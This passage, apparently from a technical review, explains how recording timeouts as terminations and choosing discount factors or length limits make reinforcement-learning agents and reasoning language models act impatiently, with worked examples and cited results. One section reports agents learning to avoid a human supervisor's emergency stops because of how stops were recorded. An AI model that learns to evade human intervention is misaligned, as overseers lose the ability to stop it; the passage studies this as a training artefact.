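The benefit of the countdown also varied between models. GPT-4.1 improved from 44.7% to 72.0%, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off stayed at about 31%. Five of ten model configurations showed a statistically significant gain. These models received the deadline in a prompt and were not trained on this task, so their results don't show what an agent would learn from repeated experience of the same limit.

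Agents can behave erratically when they aren't told the horizon. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents in repeated games that don't know the number of rounds act as if they were randomly mixing short-term and long-term play. The pattern depends heavily on the model.

A training reward can include a deadline. *Timely Machine* (2026) trains a language model that is given its time limit and receives no reward if it finishes late. A successful answer within the limit also earns a bonus that grows with the share of the time used. The bonus rises quickly at first and then flattens. Using 90% of the time earns about 99% of the maximum bonus, so the model has little reason to risk finishing late for the rest.

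### When the clock itself misleads

An agent can keep the habits it learned under a training deadline after that deadline is relaxed, so raising the limit later won't necessarily make it use the extra time. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained agents to carry out tasks on websites with limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps. The agent trained with 5 steps often stopped too early in later tests, even though it was allowed far more. Training had reinforced only successful attempts, and within 5 steps only direct routes succeed. The agent trained with 20 steps also succeeded through exploratory actions, such as going back or trying a random link, so training reinforced those too.

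Giving an agent a clock can also lead it to rely on time when it should be tracking events. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) examines robot policies that have a memory and learn by imitating demonstrations. The demonstrations run at a steady pace, so elapsed time is a good guide to how much of the job is done. After a pause in which nothing happened, the policies overestimated their progress. Training had not penalised relying on time, because the demonstrations contained almost no pauses.

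## What happens when a time limit is recorded as a real ending?

A walking robot has no natural deadline, but engineers usually train it in short episodes, so each cutoff is a truncation. If the software records the cutoff as a termination, the agent learns to expect no reward after it. Pardo and colleagues call this a common mistake. It can make an agent act impatiently even when its rewards and discount factor are what the engineer intended.

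### The wrong target

Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, and never falls. With γ = 0.99, its value at any step is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. When a time limit interrupts it, the learning target for the last step should be

reward + γ × value of the state where the episode stopped = 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100

If the software treats the timeout as a termination, the target is only

reward = 1

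The second target assigns zero value to the future, as if the robot had just fallen and could never get up. The estimate for the interrupted position moves towards 1, and the position before it then bootstraps from an estimate that is too low. The error spreads back through earlier positions just as a real loss would.

Partial-episode bootstrapping uses the correct target. Pardo and colleagues point out that this rule suits any ending that isn't part of the task. For example, when training starts the agent near the goal and gradually moves the starting point further away, an engineer can stop each episode once the agent reaches a state whose value it has already learned, and bootstrap from that value.

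With the wrong target, an agent that has a clock learns a separate value for each number of steps left. In 200-step episodes, the upright robot's value would fall from 87 on the first step to 1 on the last. Those values are correct only if the robot really stops after 200 steps. An agent without a clock can't tell the last step from the others (state aliasing), so it averages the right and wrong targets.

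### How much of the future goes missing

Suppose every episode lasts T steps and a timeout is equally likely to fall on any visit to a state. One update in T then uses the reward r alone, and the others add γ times the next state's value V′. The average target is

(1/T) × r + (1 − 1/T) × (r + γ·V′) = r + γ·(1 − 1/T)·V′

This is the ordinary target with γ·(1 − 1/T) in place of γ. The timeouts act as a constant chance of stopping, which has the same effect as discounting. With γ = 0.99 and T = 200, the effective discount factor is 0.985, and the upright robot's learned value is about 67 instead of 100. For a reward of 1 per step, the general formula is

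learned value = 1 / [(1 − γ) + γ/T]

| Time limit, in steps | Learned value at γ = 0.99 | Learned value at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 48 |
| 200 | 67 | 167 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |
| none, or handled correctly | 100 | 1,000 |

The error matters more for agents meant to be patient. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 should multiply the value of the robot's future rewards by ten, but with a 200-step limit the learned value rises only from 67 to 167. Even at γ = 1, the learned value can't exceed T. An engineer who tries a higher γ and sees little change might wrongly conclude that the task doesn't reward patience.

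The missing value can also reverse a choice. An agent with γ = 0.99 can have 10 after 10 steps or 14 after 40 steps:

| Treatment of a 200-step limit | Value of 10 after 10 steps | Value of 14 after 40 steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 9.04 | 9.37 | 14, later |
| Termination | 8.60 | 7.66 | 10, sooner |

The agent switches from waiting for the 14 to taking the 10 when the limit falls below about 860 steps. With the 1,000-step limit common in simulated-robot tasks, it would still narrowly prefer to wait. If the limit were short enough that the agent took the 10, the γ = 0.99 in the configuration file would not explain that choice.

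These figures assume that the agent has no clock or other clue to the time, that it learns from one-step targets, that its estimates have settled, and that timeouts occur at the same rate in every state on the way to a prize. The last assumption is roughly true of a robot that repeats the same stride throughout an episode, but not of an agent that begins every episode at the choice. Such an agent would always reach either prize within a 200-step limit, so timeouts would not affect its values, but it would never reach the prize of 14 within a 30-step limit.

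The formula also assumes that every episode runs to the limit. If most episodes end early because the robot falls, timeouts occur less often than once every T steps and the distortion is smaller. Since the robot falls less often as it learns, its effective discount factor can drop during training even though the configured γ stays the same.

### Methods that use complete returns

A Monte Carlo learner adds up the rewards that followed each state, so it has no next-state value to include or leave out. Its total stops at the cutoff. For the upright robot with 200-step episodes and no clock, these totals average about 57, even lower than the 67 that one-step bootstrapping gives.

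Bootstrapping gives the higher figure because it includes some value from rewards that the agent has no time to reach. Three steps before the limit, a one-step learner that can't observe the time remaining adds the value of a typical next state, and that value partly reflects visits with far more than three steps left.

Complete-return and one-step learners differ most clearly on distant prizes. If the agent may face the choice at any point in a 50-step episode, a complete-return learner reaches a prize 40 steps away on only 20% of its attempts and never reaches one 60 steps away. A one-step learner multiplies the usual discount weight by 0.98⁴⁰ = 0.45 for the nearer prize and 0.98⁶⁰ = 0.30 for the farther one.

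Pardo and colleagues note that Monte Carlo methods aren't susceptible to this leakage, which is an advantage if the time limit is real. If the task actually continues past the limit, these methods still leave out all the reward after the cutoff. Adding an estimate of the remaining value at the end, which means bootstrapping once, fixes this. PPO, the algorithm in many of the experiments below, combines targets of many lengths, so it falls between Monte Carlo methods and one-step bootstrapping.

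### Looking past a real ending

Software can make the opposite mistake and add a future value after a true termination. The effect depends on which value it adds.

If a robot falls and the episode really ends, training never updates the value estimate for the fallen position. In a table that starts at zero, that estimate stays at zero, so adding it to the training target changes nothing. A neural network, however, estimates unfamiliar positions from similar ones, and may give the fallen robot nearly the same value as an upright one. Adding that value would mean that falling barely lowers the estimated return, and the trained robot would then look reckless.

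The software may instead start the next episode before it looks up the "next state", so each ending appears to lead straight into another run. For the cart at the fork with γ = 0.999, the correct values are 9.95 for going left and 14.13 for going right, so the cart should turn right. If every unloading appears to lead back to the fork, always going left is worth about 1,660 and always going right about 240, so left wrongly looks better.

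The cart now turns left because a run on the left takes 6 steps, counting the unloading, while a run on the right takes 61. A slow run delays all the imaginary runs after it, so the agent is in effect comparing reward per step. This means an agent can also become impatient because its values include too much future reward, from runs that will never happen.

### Cases in which the agent's choices changed

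Pardo and colleagues' Two-Goal Gridworld shows the effect of timeout handling most clearly. The agent starts in a random cell of a grid that has a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, and staying put gives 0. An episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or after three steps.

Pardo and colleagues trained three versions with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for each action in each cell, and a discount factor of 0.99:

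- The standard agent, which treated timeouts as terminations and had no clock, always headed for the closest goal, even without enough time to reach it.
- The time-aware agent headed for the closest goal if it had enough time, and otherwise stayed put.
- The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always headed for the goal worth 50.

The standard agent's values follow the averaging formula. With three-step episodes, about a third of its updates end in a timeout, so its effective discount factor is 0.99 × 2/3 = 0.66. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49, and each additional move away from the goal multiplies the value by 0.66 and subtracts 1. The table covers only the goal worth 50.

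| Moves to the goal | Correct value with no time limit | Standard agent's value | Correct value with three steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 44.6 | 12.0 | 0 |

The standard agent's estimate of 12 for a cell four moves from the 50 is wrong for either version of the task. It is too high if the episode really ends after three steps, because the agent can't reach the 50 in time, and too low if the limit exists only for training. If the cell were also one move from the 20, this agent would choose the 20, which is worth 19 after the cost of the move. With partial-episode bootstrapping, it would choose the 50.

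All three agents took random actions during training, so differences in exploration can't explain the result. The same rewards and the same γ led to different goals. But the three-step limit makes the distortion unusually strong, and the experiment provides little evidence about its size in tasks with hundreds of steps.

The other clear case involves a human supervisor's emergency stop. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study agents that learn from being stopped. Their method starts from an existing policy, the prior, which usually comes from imitating an expert. It adjusts that policy to avoid stops while keeping it close to the prior. Each stop gives a reward of −1, and every other step gives 0.

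The stop ends the episode, but the task would have continued without it. Pronovost and colleagues therefore treat it as a truncation, so the target is −1 + γ × the value of the next state. If they recorded it as a termination, the target would be just −1.

To test the effect of the ending by itself, they recorded stops as terminations and removed the penalty in Lunar Lander, a task where a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. Every reward was then 0, so the policy should have stayed close to the prior. Instead, it learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed.

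Stopping can lower the agent's score on the training objective here even when the reward is always zero. The objective also gives the agent credit for resembling the prior and for keeping its actions varied, and an agent that has stopped can't collect any more of it. Pronovost and colleagues explain that this lost credit outweighs the other terms in the objective.

The collapse alone would be weaker evidence, since this training method can fail for other reasons. For example, a zero-reward run on a simulated half-cheetah collapsed because of the formula for the prior's action probabilities. Pronovost and colleagues replaced that formula in all their main experiments, including the Lunar Lander test. The lander also triggered fewer stops as its success rate fell, which a general breakdown in training would not obviously produce.

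However, avoiding stops isn't enough to identify this error. A baseline method that learned from the stop penalty without using the prior sometimes avoided stops by staying away from the ground, since it had no reason to land. The zero-penalty test is more informative because the agent had no stop penalty to avoid.

Recording a stop as a termination can reduce an agent's return by far more than the stop's stated penalty. If a robot expects a reward of 1 per step at γ = 0.99, a stop with a penalty of 1 should reduce its return by 1. Recording the stop as a termination also removes future rewards worth 99, so the total reduction is 100. If the robot instead expects to lose 1 per step, the same mistake removes future rewards worth −99, and the robot would do better to get itself stopped. Whether an agent avoids or seeks a wrongly recorded stop therefore depends on the sign of the rewards it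 expects.

Real terminations affect behaviour in the same way. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) varied the bonus that a simulated two-legged walker received for each step without a fall. With no bonus, the walker struggled to discover a basic gait. A bonus of 1 gave the best results, and with a bonus of 5 the walker balanced but never stepped forward. At γ = 0.99, a walker that falls loses up to 500 in future bonuses if the bonus is 5 per step, which may explain why it stood still. An emergency stop that the software records as a termination can discourage movement for the same reason, even if the engineer never set a bonus.

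### Cases that show only lower scores

Most of the evidence on timeouts comes from comparisons of total reward. These show that handling timeouts correctly helps, but not that the wrong target made the agent prefer earlier rewards.

Pardo and colleagues used PPO to train agents to control two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker, in 300-step episodes, then tested them in episodes of up to a million steps. On both robots, PPO with partial-episode bootstrapping clearly outperformed standard PPO, even when standard PPO was trained with the usual 1,000-step limit. Longer training episodes therefore did not make up for the wrong target.

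Their score was the discounted sum of rewards. At γ = 0.99, the first 300 steps carry 95% of the weight, so the score hardly measures whether a robot can keep going. Better evidence of that comes from a Hopper trained with partial-episode bootstrapping in episodes of only 200 steps, which learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

In one cube-pushing task, the agent uses a ball to push a cube to a target on a walled floor. It receives a reward of 1 when the cube arrives, and a new target then appears elsewhere, so the task has no natural end. Agents trained in 50-step episodes, usually long enough to reach one target, and were tested on how many targets they reached in 1,000 steps. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping did far better than the standard PPO agent.

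One would expect a changed preference in this kind of task. If the next target takes another 50 steps, its reward should carry a weight of 0.61, but the weight is only 0.22 when timeouts are random and recorded as real endings. A standard agent would therefore have less reason to leave the ball and cube well placed for the next push. But we can't tell from the number of targets reached whether the agent neglected the next push or was worse at pushing.

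Recording timeouts as terminations can also do lasting damage when an agent uses *experience replay*, which stores past steps in a buffer so the agent can learn from them repeatedly. Pardo and colleagues tested this on a grid task from Zhang and Sutton (2017), in which the agent loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal and episodes stop after 200 steps. When timeouts were recorded as terminations, performance fell quickly as buffer size increased. The agent learned much faster with partial-episode bootstrapping, and buffer size then made almost no difference. The results are averages over 30 runs.

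The rewards in this task may explain why old timeouts are so harmful. A step into the goal has a reward of −1 and ends the episode, so its target is −1. A step interrupted by a timeout also has a target of −1 if the software records it as a termination, wherever the agent is. Training therefore treats each of these timeouts as if the agent had reached the goal. Early in training, the agent wanders and times out in many places, and a large buffer keeps replaying those steps long after the agent has stopped timing out there.

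Reda and colleagues tested timeout handling with a different algorithm, TD3, which learns from a replay buffer. They used different simulated robots, with a 1,000-step limit, and ran each experiment ten times. Correct handling also significantly improved the results, especially for the four-legged Ant and the Half-cheetah. These two reach the time limit more readily than the other robots, and the Half-cheetah's episodes can end only by timeout.

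In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained the four-legged robot ANYmal with PPO, using thousands of simulated copies at once. Episodes lasted 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps. Bootstrapping at timeouts raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20% on both flat and rough ground, though the robot could also learn without it.

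The table compares these robot experiments, which all use γ = 0.99. The effective discount factor comes from the averaging formula, assuming that every episode reaches the limit.

| Task | Algorithm | Training limit, in steps | Effective γ with the wrong target | Effect of correct handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube pushing | PPO | 50 | 0.970 | far more targets reached |
| Hopper and Walker | PPO | 300 | 0.987 | clearly higher discounted reward |
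| Ant and Half-cheetah | TD3 | 1,000 | 0.989 | clearly higher reward |
| ANYmal | PPO | 1,000 | 0.989 | total reward about 10–20% higher |

With a 1,000-step limit, the wrong target lowers the effective γ only from 0.99 to 0.989, which seems unlikely to explain all of the gains on the Ant and the Half-cheetah. Inconsistent targets may matter more. An upright robot that has learned a value of 91 receives a target of about 91 on 999 steps and 1 on the last. These rare, unpredictable errors are large enough to disturb a neural network even when they barely change the average.

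Rudin and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. PPO's value network, or *critic*, had a much higher prediction error without bootstrapping. They note that the critic can predict a fall but not a timeout, because its inputs don't include the time. In the upright-robot example, timeouts alone would add about 8 to the mean squared error. But a higher prediction error doesn't prove that the policy is worse, since part of the error comes directly from the faulty targets.

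A more direct test would compare an agent trained with correctly recorded timeouts and γ = 0.989 with one trained with timeouts recorded as real endings and γ = 0.99. If the two scored equally badly, heavier discounting would explain the result. If the agent with correctly recorded timeouts did better, the inconsistent targets would be the more likely cause. None of these robot studies reports that comparison.

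Reda and colleagues also point to a large ablation study of on-policy methods by Andrychowicz and colleagues (2020). On-policy methods, such as PPO, learn only from fresh experience, and an ablation study changes one design choice at a time. The effect of timeout handling in such a study depends heavily on the tasks. With γ = 0.99 and limits of 1,000 steps, the averaging formula predicts only a small change in preferences, so finding no effect there would be weak evidence about tasks with limits of 50 or 200 steps.

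### What Gymnasium separates

OpenAI Gym, for years the most widely used training interface, made this mistake easy because it didn't clearly separate timeouts from real endings. Rudin and colleagues found that *Stable-Baselines*, a popular collection of algorithms, didn't distinguish between them either, and they had to modify Gym's interface to detect timeouts. Another collection, *Spinning Up*, handled timeouts correctly in PPO by counting the steps itself.

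Gymnasium, Gym's successor, reports termination and truncation as separate signals. Towers and colleagues define termination as an episode ending because the agent has reached a particular state, such as success or failure, and truncation as it ending because time has run out. By default, Gymnasium applies a component called *TimeLimit*, which counts an environment's steps and signals truncation at the limit.

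The interface supplies the right information, but the algorithm still has to use it. If a programmer combines the two signals into a single "done" flag, the original error returns. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026), a paper on fast software for computing learning targets, reports that version 3.0.0 of the PufferLib training library has only one such flag per step and no way to supply a value after a truncation.

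An algorithm can also recognise a truncation but use the value of the wrong state. Training software often stores episodes one after another, so the entry after a truncated step belongs to the next episode. Zehnder's library therefore requires the programmer to supply the value of the interrupted state separately. In the earlier example of a cart stopped 10 steps short of the right-hand platform, that value is 13.57 and the correct target is 13.43. If the software instead reads the next entry, where the cart is back at the fork, it uses a value of 9.51 and the target becomes 9.41. This is closer to the correct target than zero is, but it still makes the right branch look worse than it is.

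Algorithms that look several steps ahead need one more precaution. PPO commonly uses *generalized advantage estimation*, which scores an action by adding up the errors in later value estimates:

Aₜ = δₜ + γ·λ·Aₜ₊₁

Here δₜ is the one-step error, meaning the reward plus γ times the next value, minus the current value. The number λ, from 0 to 1, sets how strongly later errors count. Zehnder sets out what should happen at each boundary:

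| Boundary | Next value used in δₜ | Later errors, Aₜ₊₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | zero | dropped |
| Truncation | value of the interrupted state | dropped |
| Batch of data ends mid-episode | value of the next state | set to zero |

After a truncation, the calculation must keep the future value but drop the later errors, because those errors come from another episode. A programmer who fixes the mistake of setting the future value to zero by ignoring truncations would give the last action credit or blame for what happened after the reset.

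Batches add to the confusion because PPO often updates its policy before an episode ends. Rudin and colleagues examined several implementations and concluded that many avoid the timeout problem by assuming that timeouts never happen or happen only on the last step of a batch. In the setup for their final robot policy, each robot contributed 24 steps per batch, so a full episode covered about 42 batches. A timeout could fall anywhere within a batch, so that assumption would have failed.

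Gymnasium's TimeLimit wrapper can also cause errors when a deadline is real. If a delivery robot's shift ends after 500 steps, TimeLimit reports the end of the shift as a truncation, and an algorithm that handles truncations correctly will count the value of deliveries the robot can never make. To avoid this, the engineer has to make the environment signal a termination at step 500 and include the remaining time in the agent's observations.

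## What do token discounts and length limits do to language models?

Engineers who train language models by reinforcement learning also set a discount factor and a time limit, but each time step is a *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes each written answer as an episode. Each token is one action, and the state is the question plus everything written so far. The episode ends when the model produces a marker that closes the answer or reaches a maximum length. In mathematics, software then typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, and the earlier tokens earn nothing.

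The environment is deterministic, because each new state is the old text plus one token. The only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens, so a "risky" way of answering is one that often turns out wrong. With only two possible rewards and no discounting, risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking models would all prefer the method most likely to be right. If training leads a model to prefer a less reliable method, the cause must be something other than its attitude to risk, and time is an obvious candidate.

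Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1, so a correct answer earns the same reward at any length. With γ below 1, a correct answer of T tokens would earn γ^(T − 1), which favours shorter answers. They describe this use of γ as largely unexplored. Impatience in most current models is therefore more likely to come from a length limit than from a discount.

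### Accuracy first, then brevity

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained language models with γ below 1. They wanted to shorten the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, because every token takes computing time. They first worked out what the discounted objective rewards when γ is close to 1.

Let p be the chance of a correct answer and L the average length of the correct ones. An answer that ends correctly at token τ earns γ^(τ − 1), and for γ near 1 this is roughly 1 − (1 − γ)(τ − 1). Averaging over all answers gives

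value ≈ p × [1 − (1 − γ) × (L − 1)]

As γ approaches 1, the second part approaches zero, leaving only p. If two policies are equally accurate, the one with shorter correct answers scores higher because of the second part.

The approximation is off by at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)², where H is the length limit. With H = 786, which Ayoub and colleagues used for one set of problems, the error is at most 0.003 at γ = 0.9999 and at most 0.31 at γ = 0.999. A discount factor that would make a robot very patient can make a language model quite impatient when it writes long answers. Suppose one policy is right 91% of the time with answers of 218 tokens, and another is right 90% of the time with answers of 170 tokens. At γ = 0.9999, the more accurate policy has a discounted value of 0.890 and the other 0.885. At γ = 0.999, the values are 0.732 and 0.760, so the policy with shorter answers ranks higher.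 The two policies have equal value at a γ of about 0.9998.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, the best policy is the same for every γ between some threshold and 1. This policy, called *Blackwell optimal*, has the highest accuracy in the set and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest correct answers on average. Ayoub and colleagues take this as a challenge to the common view that accuracy and length trade off, but the theorem only rules out a loss of accuracy. If the most accurate policy gives very long answers and no other policy matches its accuracy, it is still the best policy for any γ above the threshold.

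The theorem doesn't help much in choosing γ, either. Ayoub and colleagues derive a bound on how close to 1 the threshold can be, but it is extremely loose. For a deterministic problem with ten states, it guarantees the result only when γ is within about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ of 1. In practice, they searched for the lowest γ that didn't reduce training accuracy.

### A short route that sometimes fails

Ayoub and colleagues compare three policies to show what goes wrong when γ is too low. Two of them always succeed, on either the third or the fourth step. The faster one needs the fourth step 10% of the time and the slower one 50% of the time. The remaining policy always finishes on the second step but succeeds only with probability p, which is 0.9 in the table.

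| γ | Faster sure policy | Slower sure policy | Two-step policy, right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 0.95 | 0.898 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| 0.9 | 0.802 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| 0.85 | 0.712 | 0.668 | 0.765 |

At γ = 1, the two sure policies tie. Any discounting breaks the tie in favour of the faster one, which is the effect Ayoub and colleagues want. But when γ is below about 0.908, 0.9γ² + 0.1γ³ is less than 0.9γ, so the agent prefers the two-step policy and gives up guaranteed success for a 90% chance of it.

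The agent chooses the riskier option because the extra step or two needed for the safer one reduces its expected return more than the failures do. Anyone who ignores the steps could mistake this for a taste for risk, but that would not normally explain the choice, since even a keen gambler would prefer a certain prize to a 90% chance of the same prize.

The same trade-off applies to a language model that could check its work before answering. If checking raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 100%, it is worthwhile only if it takes at most 10 extra tokens at γ = 0.99, about 105 at γ = 0.999, or about 1,050 at γ = 0.9999. A model that skips a longer check would seem careless or overconfident, although it might accurately estimate how often it is wrong.

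### Discounted training on mathematics problems

Ayoub and colleagues trained their models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in its standard form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely. GRPO doesn't learn a value function, so it doesn't bootstrap from value estimates.

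Dividing by the standard deviation means that standard GRPO can push hard for brevity on questions that the model always gets right, even when γ is very close to 1 and the objective itself gives length little weight. Suppose a group consists of two correct answers, with 200 and 300 tokens of reasoning. Without discounting, both earn 1 and the model learns nothing from them. With γ = 0.9999, they earn 0.980 and 0.970, and after the division their scores are +1 and −1, the same as if one had been right and the other wrong.

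That may be one reason discounted training needs care. Ayoub and colleagues warn that a model whose policy changes too fast can collapse, learning to stop early and losing its ability to reason. They added a penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the model, and updated that copy periodically. They discounted only the reward for correctness, and counted only reasoning tokens toward the discount. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out formatting that the checking software needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

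The table gives results for GSM8K and for MATH, a harder set. They are averages over three training runs with ten evaluations each.

| Problems | Model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
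| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |

Answers became 13% to 22% shorter and accuracy barely changed, partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. Among the discounted runs whose training accuracy was at least as high as without discounting, they reported the one with the shortest answers. The results show that they could find a harmless γ for each model, but not that discounting is harmless in general.

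Two larger models, trained on a different set of problems, gave answers that were 14% to 43% shorter across four tests. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 14.0% to 19.3% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, but fell from 36.9% to 35.7% on a set of olympiad problems. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain is fewer than two more correct answers.

Ayoub and colleagues also varied γ directly, using Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K. They first had to raise the length limit to 1,536 tokens because the previous limit cut off so many of this model's answers. Lower values of γ reliably shortened the answers but could reduce accuracy, which is consistent with the three-policy example.

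Other work has accepted some loss of accuracy to save more tokens. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) report that their method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's token use by up to 65% on GSM8K while lowering accuracy by 1.7 points. On the harder problems of the 2024 AIME, it cut token use by only 16% and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

Ayoub and colleagues class Arora and Zanette's method among those that penalise length, and argue that a small enough penalty per token has the same effect as discounting. With larger penalties the two can differ, because discounting reduces only the reward for success. A wrong answer earns zero at any length, so a failed attempt is no worse than giving up. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a hard problem if it writes 2,000 tokens. At γ = 0.9999, the attempt is worth 0.05 × 0.82 = 0.04, which is better than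 giving up. If each token instead carries a penalty of 0.0001, the attempt loses 0.2 for an average gain of 0.05. Giving up is then better, and a model trained this way would appear more timid than one trained with discounting, though both were trained to be brief.

### Unfinished answers scored as zero

Even with γ = 1, training needs a maximum response length, and a model may reach it before giving an answer. The simplest rule is to score the unfinished response as it is, which usually results in a score of zero.

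Suppose a model can use a careful method that is right 90% of the time when it finishes, or a quick one that always finishes and is right 60% of the time. If the careful method overruns the limit half the time, regardless of whether its answer would have been correct, it earns 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 on average. The quick method earns 0.6, so training favours it. The careful method earns more only if it overruns less than a third of the time.

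If users will face the same limit, the quick method is the right choice. But if the limit exists only to save memory during training, the model has learned a method that is wrong 40% of the time when it could have learned one that is wrong 10% of the time. This is like recording a timeout as the real end of an episode. An observer might call the trained model reckless because it answers quickly and often wrongly with plenty of room left.

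Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, deliberately use the rule to shorten the reasoning of models that write too much. They discard every token beyond a limit of 4,000, 3,000 or 2,000, so an answer given after the limit earns no reward, and they state the limit in the prompt. In one version, they lower the limit in stages. They then test the trained models with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table shows averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

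| Training limit | R1-Distill 1.5B: accuracy, tokens | DeepScaleR 1.5B: accuracy, tokens | QwQ 32B: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 56.8%, 10,355 | 65.7%, 5,914 | 85.6%, 8,763 |
| 4,000 | 58.2%, 5,232 | 64.0%, 4,037 | 83.5%, 5,300 |
| 2,000 | 56.9%, 4,650 | 61.7%, 3,429 | 82.7%, 4,824 |
| 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 | 57.4%, 3,574 | 63.2%, 3,370 | 82.4%, 4,494 |

Much of the lost text was padding. In one example, this training cut the number of tokens a model used to understand the problem from 453 to 166. The first model lost no accuracy, but it had learned to reason only by imitating a larger model, so further training had room to improve it. The other two, which had already been through reinforcement learning, became less accurate.

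The models lost more accuracy on harder problems. With the 2,000-token limit, DeepScaleR fell from 88.5% to 86.1% on MATH500, where its answers had averaged about 3,100 tokens, and from 40.3% to 33.3% on the AIME, where they had averaged about 9,500. This is consistent with the example of the careful and quick methods, since a short limit does the most harm where long reasoning helps most. Hou and colleagues also accepted some loss in advance, because they kept the version of each model that gave the shortest answers among those whose accuracy on older AIME problems had fallen by no more than a tenth.

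However, the models didn't learn to obey the limit. On the AIME, QwQ still averaged 8,232 tokens after training with a limit of 2,000. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can still reason at length when a problem needs it. Another possible explanation is how GRPO scores answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each training question. If all of them exceeded the limit, they all scored zero and none was better than average, so the hardest questions didn't train the model to be brief.

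### Removing or softening the penalty

Partial-episode bootstrapping needs a learned value function, which GRPO lacks, so engineers who don't want to punish unfinished answers have had to find other methods. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced two that later papers often compare. It says that developers by default give cut-off answers a punitive reward, which can penalise sound reasoning merely for being long and give the model a misleading signal about what was wrong with it.

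The first remedy, *overlong filtering*, leaves unfinished answers out of the update. A cut-off answer then makes the model neither more nor less likely to write it again, as if its reward had been exactly average. In the earlier example, suppose the model uses the careful and quick methods equally often. Among the answers that finish, the careful ones are right 90% of the time and the average is 70%, so training now favours the careful method. But training would also favour the careful method if 99% of its answers were cut off, because the update would ignore them.

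The second, *soft overlong punishment*, replaces the sudden loss at the limit with a gradual one. *DAPO* sets the limit at 20,480 tokens. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens receive no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows linearly with length and reaches 1 at the limit. Before any penalty, a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, earns 0.5.

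Inside the zone, 410 more tokens lower the reward by about 0.1. Turning a wrong answer into a right one raises it by 2, so the extra tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of being right by at least 5 percentage points. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) adapts this penalty to agents whose budget varies from task to task. Its rewards are 0 and 1, so it halves the penalty to keep the same balance between length and success.

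*DAPO* reports a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME after adding each technique in turn. Filtering raised the score from 30% to 36%, an unrelated change brought it to 38%, and the soft penalty raised it to 41%. Since each step builds on those before it, the figures don't show what the soft penalty would have done alone.

Later results on filtering are mixed. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested it at several training stages with increasing length limits. Filtering stabilised training and improved results at about 8,000 tokens, but at about 32,000 the model did better without it, particularly on programming, and wrote shorter answers. An earlier project, Skywork-OR1, had found no clear benefit at 8,000 tokens.

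A plausible reason for the change is that the penalty does harm only when it hits many sound answers. In the careful-and-quick example, if the limit were longer and the careful method overran it only 10% of the time, that method would still average 0.81, even with unfinished answers scored as zero. Training would still favour the careful method, and the penalty would usefully discourage rambling.

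*VL Norm* (2025) found neither remedy effective in its tests of a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle. Filtering produced the longest answers, probably because answers that exceeded the limit were no longer penalized. The soft penalty produced the shortest answers, which *VL Norm* says limited both exploration and performance. The comparison is used to promote a rival method and covers only one puzzle and one model size, but both effects on length are what one would expect from the rewards.

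### Cutting off tasks with many turns

When a task takes many turns, with the model asking questions or using tools and reading the results, a cutoff can remove whole turns. This affects early questions most, because they bring no reward themselves and lead to reward only if the episode lasts long enough for the model to use the answers.

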